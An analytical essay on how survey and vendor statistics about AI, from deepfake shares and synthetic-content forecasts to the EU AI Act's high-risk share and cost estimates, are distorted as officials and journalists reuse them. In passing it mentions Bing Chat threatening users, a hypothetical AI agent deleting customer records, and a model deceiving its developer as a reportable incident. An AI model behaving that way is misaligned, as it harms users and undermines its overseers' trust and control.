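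Deeptrace, a company later renamed Sensity, reported in *The State of Deepfakes* (2019) that it had found 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as in its previous count. Fortune (2019) mentioned that Deeptrace was building tools to detect deepfakes and reported that 96% of the videos "it found" were pornographic. The words "it found" limit the percentage to the videos in Deeptrace's collection.

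Security Hero, which Euronews (2023) described as a website that aims to protect people from online identity fraud, published its report in 2023. According to Euronews, the report covered 95,820 videos, 85 channels and more than 100 websites linked to deepfakes. The report found that 98% of the videos were pornographic, and that 99% of the people targeted in those videos were women.

According to FactCheckNI, a fact-checking organisation in Northern Ireland, both companies searched forums and websites devoted to deepfakes, as well as popular pornography sites. This method is sensible for finding pornographic deepfakes but poor for estimating their share of all deepfakes, because other kinds are spread across social media, private messages and phone calls.

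Suppose that there are 10,000 pornographic deepfakes and 10,000 of other kinds, and that researchers find 90% of the first group but only 2% of the second. The pornographic share of their sample is then

9,000 / (9,000 + 200) ≈ 98%

although the true share is 50%. The actual search rates are unknown, so the true share could be close to 98% or well below it.

Security Hero made the problem worse by presenting its 95,820 videos as the total number online. Other counts from the same period show that this can't be right. Wired's *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023) reported an independent researcher's count of at least 244,625 videos uploaded to the 35 largest deepfake pornography websites. Some may have been duplicates or since removed, but the count is more than two and a half times Security Hero's total. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), an academic study,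 found 43,000 videos on a single site in November 2023.

The well-known claim that deepfakes increased by 550% between 2019 and 2023 comes from comparing two companies' counts, Deeptrace's 14,678 and Security Hero's 95,820. Part of the increase could be due to one company having searched more thoroughly than the other.

### Changes to the 98% in official use

In March 2026 the European Commission used the figure in its *Gender Equality Strategy 2026-2030*, writing that "some studies show that 98% of all deepfakes on the internet" are pornographic. The footnote cites one report, by the company Security Hero. Security Hero had counted videos, but the Commission extended the claim to all deepfakes, which would include voice recordings and still images.

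By comparison, Reality Defender, a company with something to sell, mentioned the sample that the Commission had left out. It reported on its website that Security Hero had analysed 95,820 videos and found 98% of them to be pornographic.

Other people who repeated Security Hero's figures changed the wording too:

- Balueva and Karagianni (2026), in *Generative AI and Gender-Based Violence in Europe*, wrote three weeks after the strategy came out that "Studies have shown" the 98%. The Commission's "some" had gone.
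- Eunews quoted the commissioner presenting the strategy, Hadja Lahbib, as saying that 99% of AI-modified pornographic "images" depict women. Security Hero had studied videos.
- Agence Europe reported that Christel Schaldemose, a vice-president of the European Parliament, had spoken of pornographic deepfakes, "98% of which target women". In Security Hero's report, 98% is the pornographic share of all the videos, and the share of targets who are women is 99%.

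Schaldemose's figure is only one percentage point off the original finding, so the error hardly matters. The claim about "all deepfakes" is a bigger change, even though the Commission copied the number correctly.

Politicians in Northern Ireland also used both companies' figures in a debate in January 2026. Two members of the regional assembly put the pornographic share of deepfakes at 98%, which is Security Hero's figure. A third, Gerry Carroll, said that 96% of deepfakes were non-consensual pornography and that 99% of that material featured women. The 96% came from Deeptrace, but Deeptrace reported that all of the pornographic deepfakes it analysed targeted women. Security Hero gave the figure of 99% for women. Deeptrace's report also had a 99% figure, which Cox, who covered the report for Vice, described as the share of people in the pornographic videos who were actresses and musicians.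 Carroll therefore either combined the two companies' reports or confused two of Deeptrace's findings.

Carroll's office told FactCheckNI that it had found the figures in a campaign group's press release, which cited Sensity. The fact-checkers traced all the politicians' figures to the companies and concluded that each was "supported by evidence". They described how the companies had searched, but did not discuss whether the results could represent all deepfakes. Their main caveat was that the technology was changing quickly. A fact-check like this confirms that a politician quoted a report correctly, but readers still have to judge whether the report is reliable.

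Results differ between samples. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, classed 23% of the deepfake cases it analysed in the AI Incident Database as explicit content, 31% as fraud and 22% as political. Khalil cites data from another company, Resemble AI, in which 137 of 821 attacks in the first half of 2026 (about 17%) involved non-consensual sexual images.

These lower figures are no more reliable as estimates of the share of all deepfakes that are sexual. They count incidents that reached the news, and a single incident may involve thousands of files. Victims of sexual deepfakes often stay anonymous or never report what happened, whereas journalists are likely to cover a fraud that costs a company millions. The lower figures therefore probably understate the sexual share, while the higher ones probably overstate it.

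The finding that nearly all targets of pornographic deepfakes are women is much more reliable. Both companies searched thoroughly for these videos and found almost the same result. There is no obvious reason why their searches would have missed large numbers of videos of men.

The 8 million and the 98% appear in consecutive sentences of the European Parliament's briefing, but they should not be combined. Multiplying them gives 7.84 million pornographic deepfakes in 2025. But the 8 million probably began as an estimate of videos and voice recordings on social media, and the 98% comes from a search that concentrated on pornography and deepfake sites. Many voice deepfakes are attempts at fraud, so the pornographic share of a collection of videos can't simply be applied to a total that includes voice recordings.

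### "90% of online content" by 2026

Another famous number in Europol's 2022 report began as a forecast. Europol wrote that experts estimated "as much as 90%" of online content might be synthetic by 2026. The footnote cites *Deepfakes*, a 2020 book by the political consultant Nina Schick, but gives no page number.

Schick gave a more limited version in an April 2021 interview with Wiblin (transcript in Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*). She said that "some experts" expected up to 90% of *audiovisual* content online to be synthetic by the end of the decade, and twice called this a "punchy stat". Wiblin called it "a big forecast".

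Europol's version covers all online content, including text, and gives a date about four years earlier. The agency may not have made these changes itself, since it cited the book and not the interview. Schick had also given a shorter timescale before, in an October 2020 talk reported by the marketing publication WARC. She imagined a time "five or six years down the line when synthetic media is ubiquitous". That would be 2025 or 2026, but WARC's article doesn't mention the 90% figure.

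One of Schick's experts may have been Victor Riparbelli, the chief executive of Synthesia, a London company that sells software for making AI videos. In the interview, Schick praised Synthesia's work immediately before giving the 90% figure. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalled making a similar prediction in 2020, that AI would generate 95% of internet content by 2025.

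| Date | Forecaster | What would be synthetic | Share | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, as recalled in 2025 | Riparbelli | Internet content | 95% | 2025 |
| October 2020 | Schick, in WARC | Media would be "ubiquitous" | Not given | 2025 or 2026 |
| April 2021 | Unnamed experts, in Wiblin and Harris | Audiovisual content online | Up to 90% | End of the decade |
| 2022 | Unnamed experts, in Europol | Online content | As much as 90% | 2026 |

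The similarity between the forecasts does not prove that Schick's figure came from Riparbelli. If it did, Europol was passing on a sales forecast by someone whose company would benefit from the growth he predicted. *Deepfakes and the Infocalypse*, a web page that summarises the book, says Schick has held an advisory role at Synthesia. It gives no dates, so she may have taken the role after writing the book. Europol's report uses the word "experts", which does not reveal any of these connections.

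Europol kept the words "as much as" and "may". It also explained that synthetic media meant anything generated or manipulated with AI, and that most of it served harmless purposes such as gaming or improving services. O'Reilly's chapter calls the number a "staggering statistic" and attributes the prediction to Europol instead of the experts. IBTimes UK wrote that Europol "warned" of it, and used the number to support a story about scams. Neither version keeps Europol's qualifications or mentions Schick.

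The forecast is hard to check even now that 2026 is nearly over, because "online content" could mean everything on the internet or only what people add in a year, and could be measured in files, hours of video or views. Riparbelli admitted that it was "hard to measure where we are exactly".

The best-known measurement of AI-generated content online comes from the marketing firm Graphite. In 2025, it ran an AI detector over 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that AI had written roughly half of the recent ones. Detectors make mistakes, the archive leaves out many sites that block it or charge for access, and the sample contained no videos, images or social media posts.

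If AI writes half of new articles, its share of all articles is still much smaller. Suppose a website publishes 100 articles a year for ten years, and AI writes half of them in the last two years. AI has then written 100 of the 1,000 articles, or 10%. Graphite's result shows that AI writing became very common within a few years, as the forecasters expected. It doesn't support the 90% figure for online content in general, and it can't test Schick's version of the forecast, which was about audiovisual content and runs to the end of the decade.

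### McKinsey's adoption rate in the AI Index

Survey figures can also gain authority when a university republishes them. Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly collection of data about AI, written partly for policymakers. It relies on McKinsey's survey for the share of organisations that use AI. The economy chapter of the 2025 edition credited McKinsey and correctly reported that 78% of *respondents* said their organisations used AI in at least one function. In the summary at the front, this became "78% of organizations reported using AI in 2024".

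The shorter sentence omits the definition of use and the sample. "Organizations" sounds like firms in general, which McKinsey's respondents do not represent. Eurostat's rate of AI use among EU firms with at least ten employees was only 13.5% in the same year.

An official who takes the 78% figure from the summary can cite Stanford, and a reader would have no reason to think it came from a consultancy. By coincidence, the Atlanta Fed's employment-weighted rate for late 2025 was also 78%, so a 78% figure given without a source could be either one.

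Deeptrace's 96% figure passed through a similar intermediary. The first International AI Safety Report, which many academics helped to write, cited it in 2025 as the finding of "a 2019 study". FactCheckNI then described the Safety Report as a major international study that had highlighted these results. The Safety Report had not repeated the research, so its citation did not strengthen the evidence.

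### Why officials borrow figures, and why people trust them

In 2025, an official describing the scale of the deepfake problem had to use a company's figure or give none, because there were no official figures. Negreiro noted that the EU had no monitoring indicators for children's online use. The Commission plans to pay for a second survey on gender-based violence that will cover new forms of online abuse, but not until 2027–2028. Most people assume that a government has checked its numbers, and many governments have statisticians who could do so.

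Officials can also have an interest in publishing a large number. ACE called the growth of deepfakes "scarily rapid" in an article about its own detection projects, and a year later the government cited the figure of 8 million when it introduced a new programme with Microsoft. This doesn't mean anyone chose the number dishonestly, but readers would notice the same interest immediately if a security company had written the article.

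Journalists then simplify the official version. ACE had described deepfakes as "arguably the greatest challenge of the online age". Biometric Update dropped "arguably" from its headline, *UK government declares deepfakes ‘greatest challenge of the online age’*, but kept it in the article. Reuters' phrase "government figures" was accurate in that the government had published the figures, but readers could easily think the government had also produced them. Reuters itself had reported DeepMedia's estimate less than three years earlier.

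A precise footnote makes a figure easier to trace. The Commission linked to Security Hero's report, so anyone could find out within a minute that the sample consisted of videos. Europol cited a whole book, which is harder to check, and the British pages gave no reference for the 8 million. A footnote does not make a figure more accurate, however, and few journalists will read one if the sentence above it contains the phrase "Some studies show".

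Public bodies can also run their own surveys and describe exactly what they measured. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked people whether they had come across a deepfake in the previous six months. It reported that 43% of those aged 16 and over and 50% of children aged 8 to 15 "believed" they had. "Believed" is the right word, because people miss convincing deepfakes and sometimes mistake real videos for fakes. The survey shows how many people think they have come across a deepfake, which is useful to a regulator concerned about trust in the media, but it can't show how many deepfakes there are.

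No systematic study appears to have measured how often policy documents about AI cite vendors or consultancies, or how accurately. The examples here are famous because many people repeated them, so they may be worse than average. A fair test would trace every figure about AI in a random sample of government documents, then count how many lead back to data and how many still match it.

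## Deciding what a survey figure can support in AI policy

A company's figure that is too rough for officials to base a budget on may still be good enough to justify an inquiry. In a draft rule or an impact assessment (a document setting out a proposed law's expected costs and benefits), officials usually use a figure for one of four purposes, each of which needs different evidence.

| Use | What the official claims | What the figure needs |
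|---|---|---|
| Showing that a problem exists | This happens | A few verified cases |
| Sizing a problem | It happens this often, or costs this much | A defined population, a sample that represents it, and a range |
| Comparing options | This rule would do better than that one | The same method for each option, and a ranking that survives the likely errors |
| Setting a threshold | Firms on this side of the line must comply | Data on cases near the line, and a test that gives the same answer whoever applies it |

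A convenience sample can show that a problem exists, as long as someone checks the cases. If three firms in a vendor's survey can document that an AI agent deleted their customer records, the problem is real, regardless of who paid for the survey or what percentage of respondents reported it.

Showing how large a problem is takes much stronger evidence than showing that it exists. The British government gave no source for its figure of 8 million deepfakes, so the figure can't establish the size of the problem, although nobody doubts that deepfakes exist. Comparisons can tolerate more error, because some errors affect every option equally. If an estimate overstates the costs of two rules by a fifth each, it still correctly identifies the cheaper rule.

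Legal thresholds are the hardest policy choice to support with a survey figure. Suppose a vendor finds that firms with more than 50 AI agents report more incidents than others. That is a good reason to look into large deployments. But if only 12 respondents had between 40 and 60 agents, the survey contains almost no evidence on whether a legal duty should start at 40, 50 or 60. A badly placed threshold will burden some harmless firms and exempt some dangerous ones, and similar firms will fall on different sides of it if they count their agents differently.

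### The share of AI systems that are "high-risk"

The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which came into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and requires transparency for others, such as chatbots. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants. The law costs more as more systems fall into this category.

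The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Nobody had counted them, and lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. The Commission reasoned that a category for exceptional cases should be small. Renda and colleagues (2021) produced the cost estimates in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They assumed a share of 10% and wrote that "the actual proportion is unknown".

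A much higher figure appeared in December 2022, when Liebl and Klein (2022) reported in *AI Act Impact Survey* that 33% to 50% of AI systems would be high-risk. They worked for the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that helps companies use AI, and surveyed 113 start-ups and other AI developers in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. According to the slide version, appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), national AI associations helped distribute the questionnaire. Many members of such associations would have to comply with the law.

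Respondents classified their own company's flagship use case. The survey asked them "in which risk class of the AI Act is it going to fall?", and they could consult the law's annexes or answer "I am not sure". About 33% chose high-risk, and ActuIA reports that another 15% were undecided. The upper figure of 50% therefore seems to count everyone who was unsure as high-risk, since the two groups add up to 48%.

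Only 65% of the start-ups had familiarised themselves with the Act before the survey, and classifying a system is difficult even with help. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built an online tool that classifies a system using up to 11 questions, and tested it on 78 employees of a large industrial company. The employees struggled with legal definitions and the scope of the law, though explanations and examples helped. A founder who answers a single question may well get it wrong, and the direction of the error is hard to guess. Some founders may have chosen high-risk out of caution or to protest against the law, and others may have avoided a label that puts off investors.

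The bigger problem is that the two figures have different denominators. The Commission's range was a share of all AI applications, including spam filters and sales forecasts, while the survey covered only the flagship products of start-ups that chose to answer. That difference could easily explain the gap between the figures. Chance alone can't explain it, because with a random sample of 113, the margin of error on 33% would be about 9 percentage points.

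Two later studies had specialists do the classifying. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) found that 18% of over 100 AI systems were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear. In 2026, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* used five AI models and human reviewers to classify 628 German start-ups. It could not classify 69 of them. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk. The models alone would have put 35% in that category, but the reviewers moved 55 start-ups to a lower-risk category.

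| Figure | Who classified | Share of | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Nobody (an assumption) | AI applications | 5–15% |
| Liebl and Klein, 2022 | The start-ups | Flagship use cases | 33%, or 48% with the unsure |
| appliedAI, 2023 | Specialists | AI systems in the sample | 18%, or 58% with the unclear |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | AI models and reviewers | Start-ups, by their riskiest use case | 25%, or 34% with the unsettled |

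The appliedAI Institute for Europe concluded that the Commission's range "does not apply to German AI startups". This doesn't follow from the 25.4%, because the institute counted a start-up as high-risk if even one of its use cases was. The 628 start-ups had 2,451 use cases, or 3.9 each on average. If every use case had the same independent chance *q* of being high-risk, then

1 − (1 − *q*)^3.9 = 0.254, so *q* ≈ 7%.

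That is well inside the Commission's range. In practice, the chances that each of a company's products is high-risk are not independent, since a company that makes one medical product probably makes several. The high-risk share of use cases would also be about 25% if high-risk start-ups had only high-risk products, but about 6% (142 / 2,451) if each had just one high-risk product. The institute classified every use case, so it could publish the actual share.

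### From an assumption to a target

Liebl and Klein recommended that lawmakers narrow the high-risk criteria "to get closer to the anticipated 5%-15%". The law firm Burges Salmon passed on the recommendation in *EU AI Act how will startups be impacted*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had already asked in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022) whether lawmakers should cut the number of high-risk areas if the true share of high-risk systems turned out to exceed 10%.

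These proposals take an assumption made to estimate costs and use it as a target for setting the legal threshold. The 5% to 15% range was a guess about how many systems the criteria would cover, and it wasn't chosen because the remaining systems were safe. If a third of start-ups build tools that decide who gets a job or a loan, the stricter rules may be appropriate for all of them. A high share is a good reason to recalculate the cost and hire more inspectors, but to justify moving the threshold, lawmakers would need evidence about how much harm the systems near it do.

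The final Act exempts some systems on the sensitive list, such as those that only carry out a narrow procedural task. It is unclear how much the survey contributed to that change.

The surveys do support the more modest claim that many companies could not tell whether their product was high-risk, and that specialists were often unsure too. This was enough to justify official guidance, even without an exact percentage. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, released as a draft for consultation in 2026, contains practical examples of the kind that helped employees in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues.

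### The €31 billion estimate

The high-risk share was also the main issue in a dispute about the law's cost. Mueller (2021) wrote in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

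The figure comes from the cost study for the Commission, which reached its totals in three steps:

1. An average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting all the requirements costs up to €29,277, or 17.2% of that.
2. European spending on AI is 22% of the world total. For the world total, Renda and colleagues took a low forecast from Allied Market Research and a high one from Grand View Research, two firms that sell market reports.
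3. Multiplying the spending by 17.2% gives the cost if the law covered every AI system and companies did nothing to comply already.

Under the high forecast, spending from 2021 to 2025 totals €182 billion, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion, so Mueller's headline figure is the most expensive case in the study. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems and that companies already do some of the work, such as checking that their products are accurate.

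This table adds up the study's yearly costs for 2021 to 2025 and applies the different shares to them. All rows except the last deduct the work companies already do.

| Share of AI that is high-risk | Low market forecast | High market forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €0.5 billion | €1.2 billion |
| 10%, as in the study | €1.0 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 15% | €1.6 billion | €3.6 billion |
| 33% | €3.4 billion | €8.0 billion |
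| 50% | €5.2 billion | €12.1 billion |
| 100% | €10.4 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 100%, with no deduction | €13.6 billion | €31.3 billion |

Even if half of all AI were high-risk, the cost would be well under half of Mueller's figure. But the totals in the table are very uncertain, because the choice of market forecast more than doubles them and the high-risk share can change them tenfold. Other inputs matter less. The study valued staff time at €32 an hour, which most experts at a workshop considered too low, but doubling the wage would raise the cost per system by a little over a third. The totals leave out certification and the cost of setting up a quality management system (a company's documented procedures for controlling its products).

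Even this rough estimate was good enough for the Commission to compare the cost of a law for high-risk systems with that of a law for all AI, because the narrower law costs less as long as the high-risk share of AI systems is below 100%. The estimate could not show whether the benefits were worth the cost, or how many inspectors governments would need.

Mueller defended the €31 billion figure, telling Tech Monitor that the Commission had chosen 10% "arbitrarily". He was right about the 10%, and CEPS conceded that researchers could challenge it. He argued instead that up to 35% of the European economy was exposed, which he calculated by adding up the value of whole sectors such as education, finance and health. But the Act covers only particular uses within those sectors, such as software that assesses students. Even if 35% were correct, the cost would be about €11 billion (35% of €31.3 billion),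 not €31 billion. However, ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) notes that the estimate leaves out costs that are hard to quantify, such as founders moving abroad.

Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* criticised the Commission's cost analysis as well as Mueller's. CEPS was defending its own work for the Commission, but readers can check its two objections against the published tables.

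### What happened to the cost figures

Mueller also wrote that a small business could face costs of "up to €400,000" for one high-risk product. According to CEPS, he had probably added the study's highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to a yearly maintenance cost of €71,400. Voss then wrote that such a system costs "at least €400,000", which turned a maximum into a minimum. He divided that figure by the profit of a business with €10 million in sales and a 10% margin, and concluded that profits would fall by 40%.

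Both headline figures were still in use in March 2026, when the EU was negotiating a delay to the high-risk rules. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, argued for the delay on behalf of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association. The article does not explain the €31 billion in its title. In the text, Bonefeld-Dahl warns of losing "up to 40% of profits" and 20% of AI investment.

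The article also puts a small company's initial costs at between €320,000 and €600,000, citing the Commission's study for the lower number. The appliedAI Institute for Europe quotes that study as giving a range of €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees, so the article seems to have turned the study's upper limit into its own lower limit. The €600,000 comes from a German industry study and includes €300,000 in yearly running costs, which are not initial costs.

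DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate for the whole law is €3.3 billion a year. In the study, €3.3 billion is the *worldwide* cost in 2025 under the high forecast, and the EU cost is €0.73 billion. The match may be a coincidence, but anyone reusing the €3.3 billion should check it first. In May 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI that is part of other products. Companies had other arguments for a delay, including missing technical standards, so the postponement can't be attributed to these figures.

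### How much evidence should a law need?

Several people in this dispute said that laws should follow the evidence. Researchers disagree about what this principle requires when the evidence is thin.

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, made a similar case that year. A later version, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, appeared in the journal *Science* in 2025. Bommasani was also a lead author of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which was written for Newsom.

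The 2024 article calls for a high standard of evidence before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policies, because a law that forces companies into expensive or permanent changes is hard to undo. If lawmakers misjudge the danger, they can burden harmless products and miss harmful ones. The article also calls for research that measures *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do without it. Restricting a chatbot achieves little, for example, if a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine.

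A government can still demand information now and keep more burdensome measures for risks that the information confirms. The 2024 article proposes a plan that matches possible measures to future conditions, so that governments are ready when evidence arrives. The *Science* article adds that policy should help generate evidence, for example by requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and by protecting outside researchers who test AI models.

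In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable, but object that a high standard of evidence favours whoever controls the evidence, which in AI is mostly the companies that a law would regulate. If lawmakers wait for proof of harm, a company can delay regulation by not disclosing what it knows. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes.

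Evidence also tends to cover what is easy to measure. Testing whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group is fairly easy, but detecting subtle bias in the associations it makes is much harder. Unprecedented disasters leave no data until they happen. Industries have also used calls for more research to delay action in the past. Casper and colleagues set recent statements about AI regulation beside testimony on tobacco from 1965 and a paper on climate change from 1990, and the wording is hard to tell apart. They also found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had business affiliations that the article did not disclose.

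One proposal is to require substantial evidence for rules about what companies may build, but much less for rules that make companies document, report and disclose, because without these disclosure rules the evidence may never appear.

Their Challenger example works less well. They say that the space shuttle flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and that this record led engineers to neglect warnings. But nine successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% (1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28, at 95% confidence), so engineers who took the evidence seriously would not have felt safe. The engineers drew a strong conclusion from weak data, which a high standard of evidence should prevent.

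Weak survey figures are a problem for both positions. They let a policy appear to meet Bommasani's standard just because a document contains a percentage. People also apply the standard selectively. Mueller told Tech Monitor that lawmakers should respond "on the basis of evidence" while he defended the €31 billion figure. Bonefeld-Dahl wrote that there was "no evidence of harm" in an article with the same figure in its headline. A fair standard would cover estimates of a law's cost as well as estimates of the harm it prevents.

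The shortage of good figures partly supports Casper's position, because officials borrow from companies when they have no data of their own. But a lower standard of evidence also lets in exaggeration. Casper and colleagues mostly describe companies that play down the risks of their products, whereas security vendors profit from fear and their surveys play up risks. If one alarming percentage were enough to justify a strict rule, the claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks could have led to one.

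Both sides support more disclosure. A duty to report incidents costs little and is easy to repeal, so it needs only evidence that incidents happen. A ban or an expensive licence needs a sound estimate of the harm and a comparison with alternatives. The two sides still disagree about disasters that would come without smaller incidents first. Better reporting would not help in time for those, so lawmakers have to decide without figures.

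Somebody also has to judge the evidence, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, do it. NeurIPS would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers there in 2023.

### What official standards cover

Governments' rules for their own statistics often don't cover figures they borrow from others. Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics requires trustworthiness, quality and value from public bodies that produce official statistics. A company's estimate in a government press release is not an official statistic, so most of the Code does not apply to it. But the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the Code, also expects departments to give sources for the figures they use in public. The web pages that used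 the figure of 8 million deepfakes gave no source for it. The regulator can criticise a department in a public letter but cannot fine it.

The American rules reach further. Under the Information Quality Act of 2000, federal agencies must follow guidelines on the objectivity, usefulness and integrity of the information they publish. "Influential" statistics must be transparent enough for a qualified outsider to reproduce them. The guidelines also apply to a company's figure if an agency appears to endorse it. People affected by an error can request a correction. But the guidelines exempt press releases, where borrowed figures often appear, and courts have generally declined to enforce the Act.

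The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, initially rejected the one for the AI Act, according to Voss. The final version still relied on an assumed share because nobody had collected the data to replace it. Officials can at least label an assumption clearly, as Renda and colleagues did, and show how the result changes with other values.

### Replacing surveys with better counts

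Officials have four main alternatives to industry surveys.

| Source | What it can count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Extra questions in official surveys | Firms that use AI, and for what | Uses and incidents that the respondent doesn't know about |
| Usage data from AI companies | Activity on the company's own service | Rival services, and whatever the company doesn't publish |
| Independent audits | Whether a firm meets a stated standard | Firms that nobody audits, and how common a failing is |
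| Mandatory incident reports | Serious events that developers notice | Events below the legal threshold, or outside the law's scope |

Official surveys could greatly improve the estimate of the high-risk share. Eurostat already asks firms about a list of AI technologies. It could add plain questions about sensitive uses, such as whether the firm uses software to rank job applicants. Lawyers could then classify the answers, so respondents would not need to know the law. The result would be a share of firms rather than of AI systems and would leave out firms with fewer than 10 employees.

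Usage data and audits give more detail than surveys do, but about fewer companies. AI companies decide which usage data to release, the problem Casper and colleagues describe. An auditor can examine records that no survey respondent would share. But if auditors find faults at three of the five largest developers, it doesn't follow that 60% of all AI companies have them.

Incident reports come closest to a direct count of harm. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Unlike survey respondents, these developers are legally required to report, and they describe particular events instead of giving an opinion.

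The definition of an incident is narrow, though. California's covers events such as a loss of control that injures somebody, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Bing Chat's threats would not have counted, because nobody was hurt. Deepfakes, most fraud and ordinary discrimination would not count either. Incident reports can therefore replace surveys about the most serious dangers of advanced models, but not surveys about adoption, project failures or everyday crime.

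A rise in reports can also be good news. Suppose developers have 20 incidents in the first year, notice 10 and report 8. The next year they have 15 incidents, and they notice and report 12. Reports have risen by half even though incidents have fallen by a quarter. To interpret the trend, officials would need to know how well developers monitor their models, and audits could help with that.

The AI Act will provide a partial count of high-risk systems, because providers must register many of the systems on the sensitive list in an EU database. The database will leave out AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems from companies that ignore the law. It also can't show what share of AI systems are high-risk, because no register lists all the others. But the number of registered systems will be more useful than a percentage for planning inspections.

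## Using survey figures in forecasts

A new law can take years to come into force, so officials also need to know how common AI will be by then. A survey figure can enter a forecast in three ways, and each can go wrong:

- As the *starting level* from which the forecast begins. This fails if the survey measured something other than the forecast's subject.
- As part of a *trend*. This fails if the producer changed the method along the way.
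- As the *measure that settles the question*, meaning the number against which people later check the forecast. This fails if nobody publishes such a number, or if several numbers would fit.

The choice of starting level can matter more than anything else in a forecast. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. Suppose that the ratio of users to non-users doubles every year, which gives the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. From the Census Bureau's 18%, adoption reaches 90% after

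log₂((90/10) / (18/82)) ≈ 5.4 years.

It takes only 1.3 years from the Atlanta Fed's 78%. Both forecasts could come true, because the 18% is a share of firms and the 78% is the share of workers whose employers use AI. Starting from one figure and checking the result against the other would be a mistake.

### Trends across a change of wording

A change of method can distort a trend. When the Census Bureau broadened the BTOS question about AI use in November 2025, the measured rate went from about 10% to 17.3%, so joining the two series makes AI use appear to rise by roughly 70% within weeks.

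The simplest solution is to report growth only within each series. Allen does this for the old wording, under which adoption grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025. The table also includes the new series, with rates taken from Kent Applied's table of the Bureau's results and 46 weeks of growth scaled up to a full year.

| Series | Period | Points a year | Relative growth a year |
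|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording | Year to September 2025 | 3.9 | 68% |
| New wording | November 2025 to October 2026 | 8.3 | 49% |
| The two joined | October 2025 to October 2026 | 14.6 | 146% |

If adoption keeps rising by the same number of points each year, the new series gives about 33% for October 2027, while the joined series gives 39%. The extra six points come entirely from counting the change of wording as growth.

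Even the separate series can't show whether adoption sped up after the change. Growth in percentage points doubled, but relative growth slowed. Neither comparison is fair, because the broader question started from a higher level and covers more kinds of use.

Forecasters who want to keep all the data in one model can fit both series with a separate term for the jump:

y = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

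Here y is the adoption rate, t is time and T is the date of the change. D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The old series grows at the rate b and the new one at b + d, while c is the jump between them. A forecast should start from the latest results and use only the new growth rate. The model can't separate the effect of the wording from any real growth in those few weeks, because c includes both.

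In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg looked for a change of pace within the old series alone. The fitted trend steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. Poleg calls this result exploratory because the method picks the best-fitting date and will find one even in fairly noisy data. A second chart shows the two wordings as separate lines.

### Why firms seemed slow to adopt AI

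Low BTOS rates misled people well before the question's wording changed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) has a precise title, but its first sentence says that AI "is yet to be widely adopted by businesses", even though the question covered only part of what businesses do.

According to the St. Louis Fed, surveys of workers soon put AI use at about 35% to 40% of workers, while the BTOS showed 5% to 7% of firms using it. Several early papers concluded that AI was spreading slowly among firms, and discussed why workers were so far ahead and what this meant for productivity. The St. Louis Fed's economists now call the disconnect "mostly illusory" and attribute it mainly to the BTOS's narrow question.

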